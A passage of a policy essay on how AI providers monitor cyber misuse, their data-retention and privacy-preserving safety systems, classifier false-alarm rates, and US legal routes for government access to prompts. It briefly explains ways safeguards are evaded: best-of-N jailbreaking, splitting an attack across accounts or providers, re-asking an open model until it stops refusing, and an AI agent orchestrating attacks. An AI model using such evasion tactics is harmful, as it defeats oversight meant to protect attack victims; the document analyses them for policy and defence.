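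The agency would need much more money than CAISI has. Rasser cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. The US government could afford that, but METR's recent fundraising suggests that a regulator would still have to compete with private groups for skilled people.

### The NSA and the flow of information

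The NSA already has skilled hackers, secure buildings and knowledge of foreign attackers that no evaluator can match. Leicht accepts a role for the agency in AI oversight but opposes making it the only overseer. The NSA could, for instance, advise a civilian regulator on whether an exploit would work, or send a provider the addresses of hostile servers. Neither task requires it to decide which models the government reviews, as it does now, or to hold a provider's customer records.

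Even if the work is divided this way, a civilian agency can generally pass what it learns to a security agency unless a law forbids it, and officials will often have sound reasons to do so. Rasser's design would make this easier. His agency would run classified computers and borrow staff from the NSA, because few other people can do the work. Those employees would eventually return to the NSA with what they had learned, which could include undisclosed flaws, even if the agency never formally shared its files.

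Suppose a false alarm about the hospital's tester reached a civilian regulator. The regulator might send it to the FBI to rule out a crime and to the NSA to rule out a foreign spy. Each agency could then keep a copy even after the provider had cleared the account. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit what the regulator may collect. It would also have to impose a purpose limit, a rule that data gathered for one use may not be put to another, and make it bind every agency that later receives the data. Leicht concedes that none of his measures would stop a government determined to get around them, and he is relying on officials who would prefer not to have the job.

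## Does catching misuse require records of who asked what?

How much a regulator could pass to the FBI or the NSA depends on what providers store. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that they cannot catch the most capable hackers by looking at one request at a time, so some system has to keep earlier requests for comparison. Since the summer of 2026, both have been building systems that compare many requests without leaving the company with readable copies. If these systems work, a provider could catch more misuse while holding less information that an official could request.

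### From one request to a pattern

A provider first checks who the customer is. An ordinary customer may give little more than an email address and a payment card, but someone who wants a less restricted model has to show documents. A misuse classifier then scores each request as it arrives. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, the classifier on Fable 5 diverts requests to an older model in under 5% of sessions. Neither check requires the provider to keep a record of the conversation, since the classifier can discard each request after scoring it.

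But a classifier that checks one request at a time will miss an attack split across several requests. Suppose a gang attacks the hospital from three accounts. One asks which versions of a remote-login program have known flaws, another asks for help with a script that logs in to many machines, and the third asks how to compress and move a large database. The hospital's own IT staff could have asked any of these questions. To detect the attack, the provider has to keep the conversations for a while, run another automated system over all of them, and link the three accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card or network address. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists coordination across accounts among the dangers that a single request may not show, along with repeated probing of safeguards and threats disguised as routine research.

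A person may then review what the system flagged. The reviewer can confirm real misuse, or learn that the account belongs to a tester working under contract, and clear it.

Only some of the steps in catching misuse require a user's real identity. A provider can use a random account number instead of a name to link requests from the same source, and that number is also enough to suspend the account. It needs a real identity mainly to stop someone from signing up again or to warn people outside the company about them. A provider can therefore keep users' identities separate from their requests for most of the work, until it reaches those last steps.

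### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began to require 30-day storage of every prompt and answer on every platform that offers the models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to Mythos-class models, which include the public Fable versions, and to future models of similar ability. ("Covered model" is Anthropic's own label and is unrelated to the NSA's threshold.) The rule overrode existing zero-data-retention agreements, under which a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Forrester pointed out that there was no opt-out. A company that wanted to keep its old terms had to keep using older models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

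Anthropic justifies the rule with attacks that only show up across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. A classifier that judges each version separately could stop 299 and answer the 300th, and the provider would never learn that someone had tried repeatedly. Espionage and extortion campaigns are also easier to detect across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of stolen passwords. A thief using a bank's account looks like the bank until someone compares the account's activity with its normal activity, which requires records of past use.

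Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one AI agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites it as an example of what screening single requests can miss. The case supports keeping some history, but it does not show that 30 days is the right amount, since a patient attacker could spread the work over two months.

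The rule also limits who can read the stored conversations. By default, no Anthropic employee can. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The rule doesn't limit how long flagged conversations can be kept. These are the most likely to describe an attack, but they will also include the work of honest testers, whose conversations will therefore be kept longer than most users'.

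Forrester said Anthropic's 30 days "lines up with" the 30 days in Trump's executive order, and called safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". The match means little, because the order's review does not involve prompts. A better reason to connect safety monitoring with government visibility is that police can seek stored prompts with a warrant.

In a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the rule led companies including Microsoft to restrict their own staff's use of the models, and that some banks, healthcare firms and law firms could not adopt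 them.

But that article's headline goes too far. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day storage is still the default, including for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. In September, Anthropic offered a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use the Fable models without storage for internal business applications until a new monitoring system is ready for them. The hospital's tester probably would not qualify, since the tester uses Mythos and works for a client.

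### Moving the records to the customer

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps each customer's prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop hacking tools, and for signs of stolen passwords. When they find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which according to Pogorelec contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security staff collect the case and look up the conversation in their own files, and nobody at Anthropic reads the conversation.

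*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that the system entered public beta in late November. Amazon and Google run the safeguards for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud. The system does not yet support Microsoft's platform. Customers must choose each protection separately, so a firm could store its own data without choosing fully automated review.

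OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. It was then testing the system with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed it as an option for approved customers, who have to set up their own storage. The system differs mainly in who gets the alert. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can show OpenAI the conversation.

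| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage in late November 2026 | Public beta | Documented option for approved customers |
| Where conversations are stored | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
| Who or what reads them | Automated systems and the customer's staff | Automated systems and the customer's staff |
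| Who gets the alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets type and severity |
| What continues regardless | Real-time classifiers and enforcement against accounts | Storage of images flagged as possible child abuse |

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert (quoted in CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia also said that, under either approach, a system can't detect behavior over time unless it stores something, so the records still exist, but the customer has them.

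The provider still learns a fair amount, because OpenAI treats account details, billing information and usage statistics as separate from the content it promises not to store. If the hospital test set off an alert, OpenAI would know which security firm was involved, when it happened and how serious it looked, but not which hospital the firm was testing. OpenAI's terms also allow it to end zero retention for a certain model by notifying the customer in writing, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them.

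Anthropic's design works best when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its password, and its staff can quickly tell whether an employee made the requests. But if the customer is a front company for a hacking group, the alert goes to the hackers. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing which organizations are eligible and by keeping its real-time classifiers running. OpenAI's design handles dishonest customers better because OpenAI gets a signal too, but it also means OpenAI learns more about honest customers.

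Neither design stops a machine from reading everything. A system that searches conversations for hacking could search them for something else if its instructions were changed, without storing any prompts. A government that wanted to know which newsrooms were asking about phone spyware would need only a new type of alert. There is no evidence that any government has asked for this, but customers would have trouble noticing if one did, because they control the storage but not the software that reads it. Gogia thinks such systems are clearly feasible and that the hard part is verifying them. An outside evaluator could inspect what the software sends back, but the evaluators now working inside the companies have other assignments.

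Both systems are also for organizations. A journalist who uses a consumer subscription to check a phone for spyware gets neither, and Anthropic stores the conversation under its consumer terms.

### Totals without names

An official can find out whether hacking requests are rising without reading any of them. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for this kind of question. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short description that leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups that come from too few people, and another automated check removes any remaining private details before an analyst sees the result. The analyst might learn what share of users want help with web programming, but not who they are.

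Clio can also reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts using similarly structured prompts to produce search engine spam. To close those accounts, someone had to trace the prompts back to them, so users stay anonymous only until the company wants to act.

Later methods improved on parts of this. In 2025 Anthropic described a monitoring method that summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, so that reviewers can spot harm that appears only across many interactions. The same year, Google researchers proposed Urania, which adds differential privacy to a Clio-like process. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of randomness, so that the published results would look almost the same whether or not any one conversation had been in the sample. Urania's results are less detailed than Clio's, but they come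 with a mathematical limit on what a report can reveal about any single conversation, whereas Clio relies on its models to leave out private details.

All these methods start from conversations the provider can read, so they protect users from whoever reads the report but not from the company that produces it. They are also bad at finding rare events, because the features that hide an individual also hide a small group. The three accounts attacking the hospital would probably be too few to form a group in Clio, and Urania's randomness could easily hide them. A government could reasonably ask for such totals (level 4) to decide how urgently hospitals need help, but it could not use them to catch the gang.

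### Why most flags would be wrong

Catching the gang requires flagging particular conversations, and most of those flags can be wrong even when the classifier is good. In a hypothetical example not based on any real provider, 1,000 of 10 million conversations are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 malicious conversations. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, which is 99,990. The provider ends up with 100,940 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred is correct, because there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every malicious one.

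Now suppose that a second check, with the same error rates, examines everything the first one flagged.

| | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | about 903 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The second check removes about 99,000 false alarms and misses only about 47 more malicious conversations. It also makes human review practical. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the first set would take four people a year, while reviewing the second would take one person about four weeks.

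This depends on the second check being independent, meaning that it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Two classifiers that read the same text often make the same mistakes, and both could mistake an authorized break-in test for misuse. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 50,000 harmless conversations would remain flagged, and fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. The second check is more independent if it uses evidence from outside the conversation, such as the firm's verified identity, its contract with the hospital or a phone call to the hospital's IT department.

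If providers had to forward every flag to the government, officials in this example would receive about 105 harmless conversations for each malicious one. Many of the harmless ones would come from security testers, system administrators and students whose legitimate work involves the subjects the classifier looks for. An agency would have no good reason to suspect someone because of an unchecked flag. Even after two independent checks, slightly more than half of the remaining flags would concern people who had done nothing wrong. The real-time hub in OpenAI's April plan would have the same problem if companies fed it unconfirmed flags.

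The privacy-preserving systems make automatic forwarding riskier in one respect, because an official cannot use an alert that contains only a type and a severity to clear the hospital's tester. OpenAI's own staff could not clear the tester either without asking the firm. The people who can recognize a false alarm work for the customer, so a fair system would have to let them respond before forwarding any report.

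A classifier's flags are much more reliable in a targeted search. If an intelligence agency tells a provider which rented servers a hacking group uses, the provider might find 10,000 conversations that came from them, of which 1,000 are malicious. The original classifier would flag 950 malicious conversations and 90 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags would be right. The improvement comes from the agency's knowledge, which excludes nearly everyone who was never a plausible suspect, and not from any change to the classifier. It is therefore better for officials to give the provider a lead than for the provider to send them everything its software finds suspicious.

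### Attackers who leave

None of this monitoring detects an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately, and the American review framework doesn't cover such models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes a model's files, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the open models AISI tested, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

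Attackers who switch from closed to open-weight models give up some capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 16, 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months was for an earlier version, GLM-5.2, which lagged further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of about 5.7 months from the security research group Lyptus Research. These groups used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has started to widen again.

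If the gap stays at six to seven months, by around January 2027 anyone will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. That is uncertain, because AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reports that another leading Chinese model was still well behind on exploits.

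Who gets the best closed models still matters, because a half-year lead over open models gives hospitals time to install updates and software makers time to fix what the stronger models find. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore went too far in June when it argued that the progress of open models had overtaken the dispute about access. But many attacks don't need the strongest model. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes in their code but had not yet sent them to users. If a criminal had done the same work on a private computer, no provider would have had a record of it.

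Monitoring may push attackers toward open models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that they will leave the providers' services if open models become about as cost-effective as closed ones, if safeguards on closed models become too strict, or if most attacks do not need the best model. Of these conditions, a provider controls only the strictness of its safeguards. Stricter safeguards help in the short run but encourage skilled attackers to go where the provider cannot see them. The essay compares six sources of knowledge about how attackers use AI and finds a weakness in each.

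| Source | What it can show | Why it may become less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | What a model can do under set conditions | Models outgrow the tests, and testers may keep results private |
| Defenders' own results | How well models break into real systems | Companies publish what suits them |
| Free hacking tools | Methods that criminals can copy | Authors may start to sell or withhold them |
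| Criminal forums | What ordinary criminals buy and discuss | Skilled attackers avoid them, and others may move to private chats |
| Traces left after an attack | How someone used AI against a real victim | Attackers can hide or fake the traces |
| Providers' logs | Exactly what an attacker asked | Attackers can use open models or split the work among providers |

Providers' logs give the clearest picture of misuse, but they are among the easiest records to evade. An attacker who splits a job among three companies leaves each with only a fragment of the record, however long it keeps its logs. Requiring every provider to keep prompts for a year would therefore greatly expand the records kept on ordinary customers but reveal very little about a gang running GLM-5.3 on its own machines. Traces left on victims' systems do not depend on which model the attacker used, but investigators often never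 see them. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to the police.

The essay expresses more optimism about measuring what models can do (level 1) than about seeing how attackers use them, and calls for governments to develop other ways of detecting misuse. One proposal is a public exchange where AI companies, cloud companies and others would pool warning signs about AI-driven attacks. This could reconnect the fragments of a split attack, but it would also pool the companies' false alarms unless they confirmed the warning signs before sharing them. Another proposal is to fund better forensic tools that can recognize an AI agent from the traces it leaves. The essay also suggests honeypots, which are decoy systems designed to attract AI agents and record what they do. Honeypots can record attacks by any model, open or closed, and they collect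 almost nothing about ordinary users because hardly anyone has an honest reason to break into a decoy.

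## When police and intelligence agencies can obtain the records

Unlike a honeypot, a provider's logs can cover all its customers, and American agencies have several legal ways to obtain them. Some require an agency to persuade a judge that it will find evidence of a crime, while others require only the provider's cooperation. Agencies can also buy some kinds of personal data without asking anyone's permission.

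### What investigators could ask for

*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarizes the Global Network Initiative's recent discussion of government demands to AI companies. The initiative's members include technology companies, civil-liberties groups and academics. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology explained that a provider may hold a user's account details, prompts and whole conversation histories, as well as its own inferences about the user. People sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine.

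A provider's records of AI agent sessions can also contain other people's data. An agent connected to someone's email, workplace chat or browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords, possibly more than the user realizes. Suppose the hospital's tester has an agent log in to the hospital's mail server to prove that an intruder could. The provider's record of that session might include messages between doctors and patients who have never used the model.

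O'Shaughnessy pointed out that governments cannot necessarily get all of this data. The company must have kept it and be able to link it to a particular user. If so, an agency can try the routes below.

| Route | Legal test | What the agency can get | Who decides beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | The records are relevant to an investigation | Name, contact and payment details, login times | Usually a prosecutor or investigator |
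| Court order | Specific facts suggest the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other account records, but not conversations | A judge |
| Warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts and answers | A judge |
| Emergency disclosure | The provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | Data needed to prevent the harm | The provider |
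| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | The information describes a cyber threat | Details of the threat, sometimes with personal data | The provider |
| Section 702 | The target is a foreigner believed to be abroad, and the agency wants foreign intelligence | Communications | A court approves the program each year; officials choose the targets |
| Purchase | No general federal test | Whatever a data broker sells | The agency |

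### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the tests in the first three rows. Congress wrote it for email and rented computing, so lawyers have had to work out whether it covers chatbots. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that it does in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026). She notes that for more than 20 years, courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer receives it. They have also treated search queries as the "contents" of a communication, which get the strongest protection. A prompt is much like a search query, and the model's answer also conveys the substance of the exchange, so police would need a warrant for either.

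Federal investigators seem to accept this. An application for a warrant to OpenAI cited the act, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Pfefferkorn warns against reading too much into the OpenAI application, because the agent may have copied standard wording from an earlier case about email.

The Constitution might require a warrant even if the act did not. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. The Supreme Court limited that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. It went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie*. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence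 Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes how police had Google identify phones within 150 meters of a Virginia credit union around the time of a robbery. The justices ruled 6–3 that obtaining about two hours of one man's location data was a search, even though he had agreed to let Google collect it.

*Chatrie* concerned location data, so it does not directly settle whether prompts are protected. But a conversation with a chatbot can easily reveal more about someone than two hours of their movements, and a court that protects location data would need a good reason not to protect prompts as well.

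While the law remains unsettled, companies' own policies help determine what police can obtain. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police a user's conversations, and a subpoena or court order for other data. It notifies the user first unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous because it lists subpoenas, court orders and warrants without specifying which data police can obtain with each.

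These rules would give the hospital's tester reasonable protection against a false alarm. Since most unchecked flags are wrong, a single flag should not amount to probable cause. Investigators could get the tester's name and payment details much more easily, since a subpoena requires only that those details be relevant.

### Searching for a person by their prompts

In a reverse search, investigators ask a company to identify everyone who did something the unknown culprit did, such as typing certain words, whereas an ordinary warrant seeks the records of a person they already suspect.

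In 2025 Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared prompts and answers. Investigators quoted them in a warrant application and asked OpenAI for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of the user who had entered the prompts. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect. Forbes called the warrant the first known federal warrant seeking user data from OpenAI.

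In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers this warrant properly limited. The agents knew what the user had written but not the user's name, so the warrant worked in reverse. But its effect was close to that of an ordinary warrant, because the text was so long and specific that it was very unlikely to match more than one account, and because the agents already had strong evidence linking its author to the sites.

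Suppose instead that a gang breaks into the hospital through its remote-login software, and investigators ask a provider for everyone who asked about that software's flaws in the previous month. The list might include the gang, but it would also include the hospital's tester, IT staff at other hospitals, students and reporters. Investigators would have no particular reason to suspect most of them. A warrant is supposed to rest on probable cause and describe specifically what police may search, and Pfefferkorn thinks reverse searches like this one are inherently too broad to meet those requirements.

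She also points out that if OpenAI can find one account from its text, it can probably find a thousand. OpenAI's policy requires a demand to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and a request like this one does not. That gives OpenAI grounds to refuse, but a judge could still order it to comply, and OpenAI could change the policy.

*Chatrie* leaves the legality of such requests open. The justices sent the question of whether the location warrant was valid back to a lower court, and the UNC School of Government notes that nobody yet knows whether police can draft a valid one. The school expects the ruling to affect demands for data on everyone who entered a given search term. Google's experience suggests that the number of requests could grow quickly. After the company began complying with these location warrants, they came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants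 it received in the United States.

### Emergencies and volunteered records

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids a provider from voluntarily giving the government a customer's conversations or account details. One exception, for emergencies, lets a provider disclose them without a judge's approval when it believes in good faith that someone could die or suffer serious physical injury. A credible threat to shut down a hospital's ventilators would qualify, but an ordinary theft of its billing data probably would not.

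A provider can reject a claim that there is an emergency. OpenAI asks police to explain why they have no time to obtain legal process and how the data would prevent the harm. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

Anthropic may have given itself more discretion to disclose users' conversations. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* reports that the policy lets the company share consumers' conversations with law enforcement on its own "good faith belief", without a court order. The policy covers Free, Pro and Max accounts but not business customers. Anthropic's policy on government requests is narrower and allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that could cause imminent physical harm or death.

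A privacy policy cannot override the Stored Communications Act. If the act covers Anthropic, the company still needs one of the act's exceptions before it can voluntarily disclose a conversation. One exception is consent, though, and a company could argue that its customers consented when they accepted the policy.

*The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, goes further, calling voluntary disclosure "largely unregulated". That is too strong for companies the 1986 act covers, but fair for many others. The foundation's preferred bill would require the government to get a warrant to compel disclosure of chatbot logs, but would still let providers hand them over voluntarily.

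### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress made it easier for companies to volunteer information about hacking. The 2015 act lets them share "cyber threat indicators" with the government and with each other, even where another law would forbid it, and protects them from lawsuits when they follow its rules. An indicator might be the address of a server used in attacks, a way around a security control or a description of a vulnerability. OpenAI wants its proposed real-time hub to carry this kind of information.

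Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. This protects bystanders better than it protects people wrongly suspected of an attack. If a company finds patients' names in a stolen hospital database, it should remove them before sharing. But if it mistakes the hospital's security tester for the attacker, the tester's account details will look directly related to the threat, so the company could leave them in.

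The act also provides for the Department of Homeland Security to pass indicators quickly to several other departments, including the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. Agencies may use them to protect networks, but also to prevent deaths or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets. The list excludes immigration enforcement and most ordinary crime, but it still lets an agency use a report about hacking in a case unrelated to hacking.

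The act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. It has lapsed twice before, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a stopgap funding law passed in September keeps the act in force for now, and that banks, utilities and other industries want its liability protections extended to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

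If the 2015 act lapses again, providers will still be able to share some information. For example, the Stored Communications Act lets them disclose information when necessary to protect their own rights and property. But without the 2015 act's protection from lawsuits, their lawyers will probably advise them to share less and more slowly. That would reduce both mistaken reports about testers and accurate warnings to hospitals.

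### Section 702 and foreign users

The procedures police use to obtain records are of limited use against a hacker abroad whom nobody expects to arrest. Intelligence agencies can instead use Section 702 to get a foreigner's communications from an American company. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their rules for choosing targets and handling data to a special court, which can approve them for up to a year. Officials then send directives to companies and pick targets without needing the court to approve each one. They may not target Americans anywhere, or anyone inside the United States.

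Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued because the law allows it until the court's existing approval runs out on March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The lapse does not excuse companies from complying with valid directives. A company that ignores one faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, while one that complies keeps its protection from lawsuits, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms.

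Officials can use Section 702 only with the help of an "electronic communication service provider", and Congress widened that term in 2024. It now includes almost any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. Congress exempted hotels and other public accommodations, homes, community facilities and restaurants. A court had ruled that one type of company fell outside the old definition, and the *New York Times* identified the company as a data center for cloud computing. Another analysis from the Brennan Center explains that the government asked for much broader wording because it did not want to reveal the type of company. The Department of Justice (2024) promised Congress that it would apply the new wording only to that type of company, and said that very few companies provided the service.

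That promise may give AI companies little comfort. If the type in question is a cloud data center, it could include the buildings where AI models run. More importantly, the government probably doesn't need the 2024 wording to reach OpenAI or Anthropic. The older definition already covered providers of electronic communication services and remote computing services, the two categories used in the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies belong in those categories. That classification would protect users' prompts from a police subpoena, but it would also make the companies eligible for Section 702 directives, even if Congress repealed the 2024 expansion.

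If a foreign hacking group uses an American model, the NSA could probably require the provider to hand over the group's prompts. This would be a legitimate use of the power, and the search would be targeted, starting with a known attacker. The companies' published figures do not show whether this has happened.

The hospital's tester is in the United States and cannot lawfully be a target. The NSA does collect Americans' emails when they write to a foreigner it is watching. This should happen less often with prompts, because a conversation with a chatbot has only one human participant. It could still happen if the foreigner pastes an American's message into a prompt, or if the foreigner's AI agent reads a shared mailbox.

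### How the FBI searched Section 702 data

The best evidence on whether agencies reuse security data is how the FBI used these messages after the NSA collected them. FBI agents could search the collection for an American's name without a warrant if they could reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In an opinion released in May 2023, the surveillance court described more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules.

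Some of these searches involved politics. An analyst ran the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and Justice Department reviewers later found that only eight had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify a search. Agents also looked up 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Americans for Responsible Innovation says a local political party, political commentators and journalists were also searched.

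One person's details could account for several of the 278,000 searches, many searches found nothing, and some agents misunderstood the standard, so the total is not a count of people whom agents spied on for political reasons. The Congressional Research Service mentions weak supervision as one explanation. Still, Congress had authorized this collection to learn about foreigners, and agents were using it to check on Americans without an adequate reason to connect them with foreign intelligence.

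The FBI's searches using Americans' details then fell sharply, from up to 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 to about 204,000 the following year, according to the intelligence agencies' own count. Some of the 2021 searches were part of an effort to find victims of foreign hackers who were attacking critical infrastructure. Supporters of visibility want the government to warn such victims, so a high count does not prove abuse.

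A software change also contributed to the fall. The FBI's system had included Section 702 data in agents' searches by default, but from 2021 agents had to choose to include it. Agents had evidently run many of the earlier searches because they took no effort, and an AI model that searches every file an agency holds could make such searches effortless again.

Congress tightened the rules in 2024. With limited exceptions, FBI staff may no longer search for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, and they need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for any search about an American. The deputy director must approve searches about politicians and the media. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the ban on searches solely for evidence of a crime achieved much, because agents can say that most searches also serve an intelligence purpose.

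This record matters most for AI data that the government keeps, such as incident reports and threat indicators. Investigators can search that data repeatedly, for new reasons, without anyone outside their agency knowing. Logs that stay with a provider are safer because investigators must send the company a new demand each time.

### Buying data

An agency can buy data instead of demanding it, if someone is willing to sell. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data for law enforcement. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* limits only what they can force a company to hand over. No court had ruled on that argument when the foundation wrote in April.

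Amodei and Guariglia worry about agencies using AI to search the data they buy. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel (2026) raises the same concern about the Pentagon, whose access to commercial models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans.

Some of a provider's own records could also reach a broker. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the law stops certain companies from giving data to the government without legal process, but not from giving it to private buyers, who can resell it to the government. If the Stored Communications Act covers a provider, this gap applies to account records, such as who used the service and when, but the act generally forbids the provider to sell conversations to anyone.

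The act does not cover many of the apps that collect personal data. If a journalist asks about phone spyware through a free app built on someone else's model, the app's maker may keep a copy of the question and might be allowed to sell it. The hospital's tester, who contracts directly with the provider, is less exposed.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many requests they receive. The latest figures are on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and earlier ones are in reports by both companies.

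| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. That is still very small for a company whose weekly users, as Pfefferkorn noted in March, made up more than a tenth of the world's population. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave investigators conversations or files from 84 accounts, in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests, but for only seven of the 20 requests for account details.

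Companies report intelligence demands separately because the government lets them publish only broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which publishes these figures after a one-year delay, reported between 0 and 99 for 2024. Since both ranges start at zero, a reader cannot tell whether either company has ever received a Section 702 directive.

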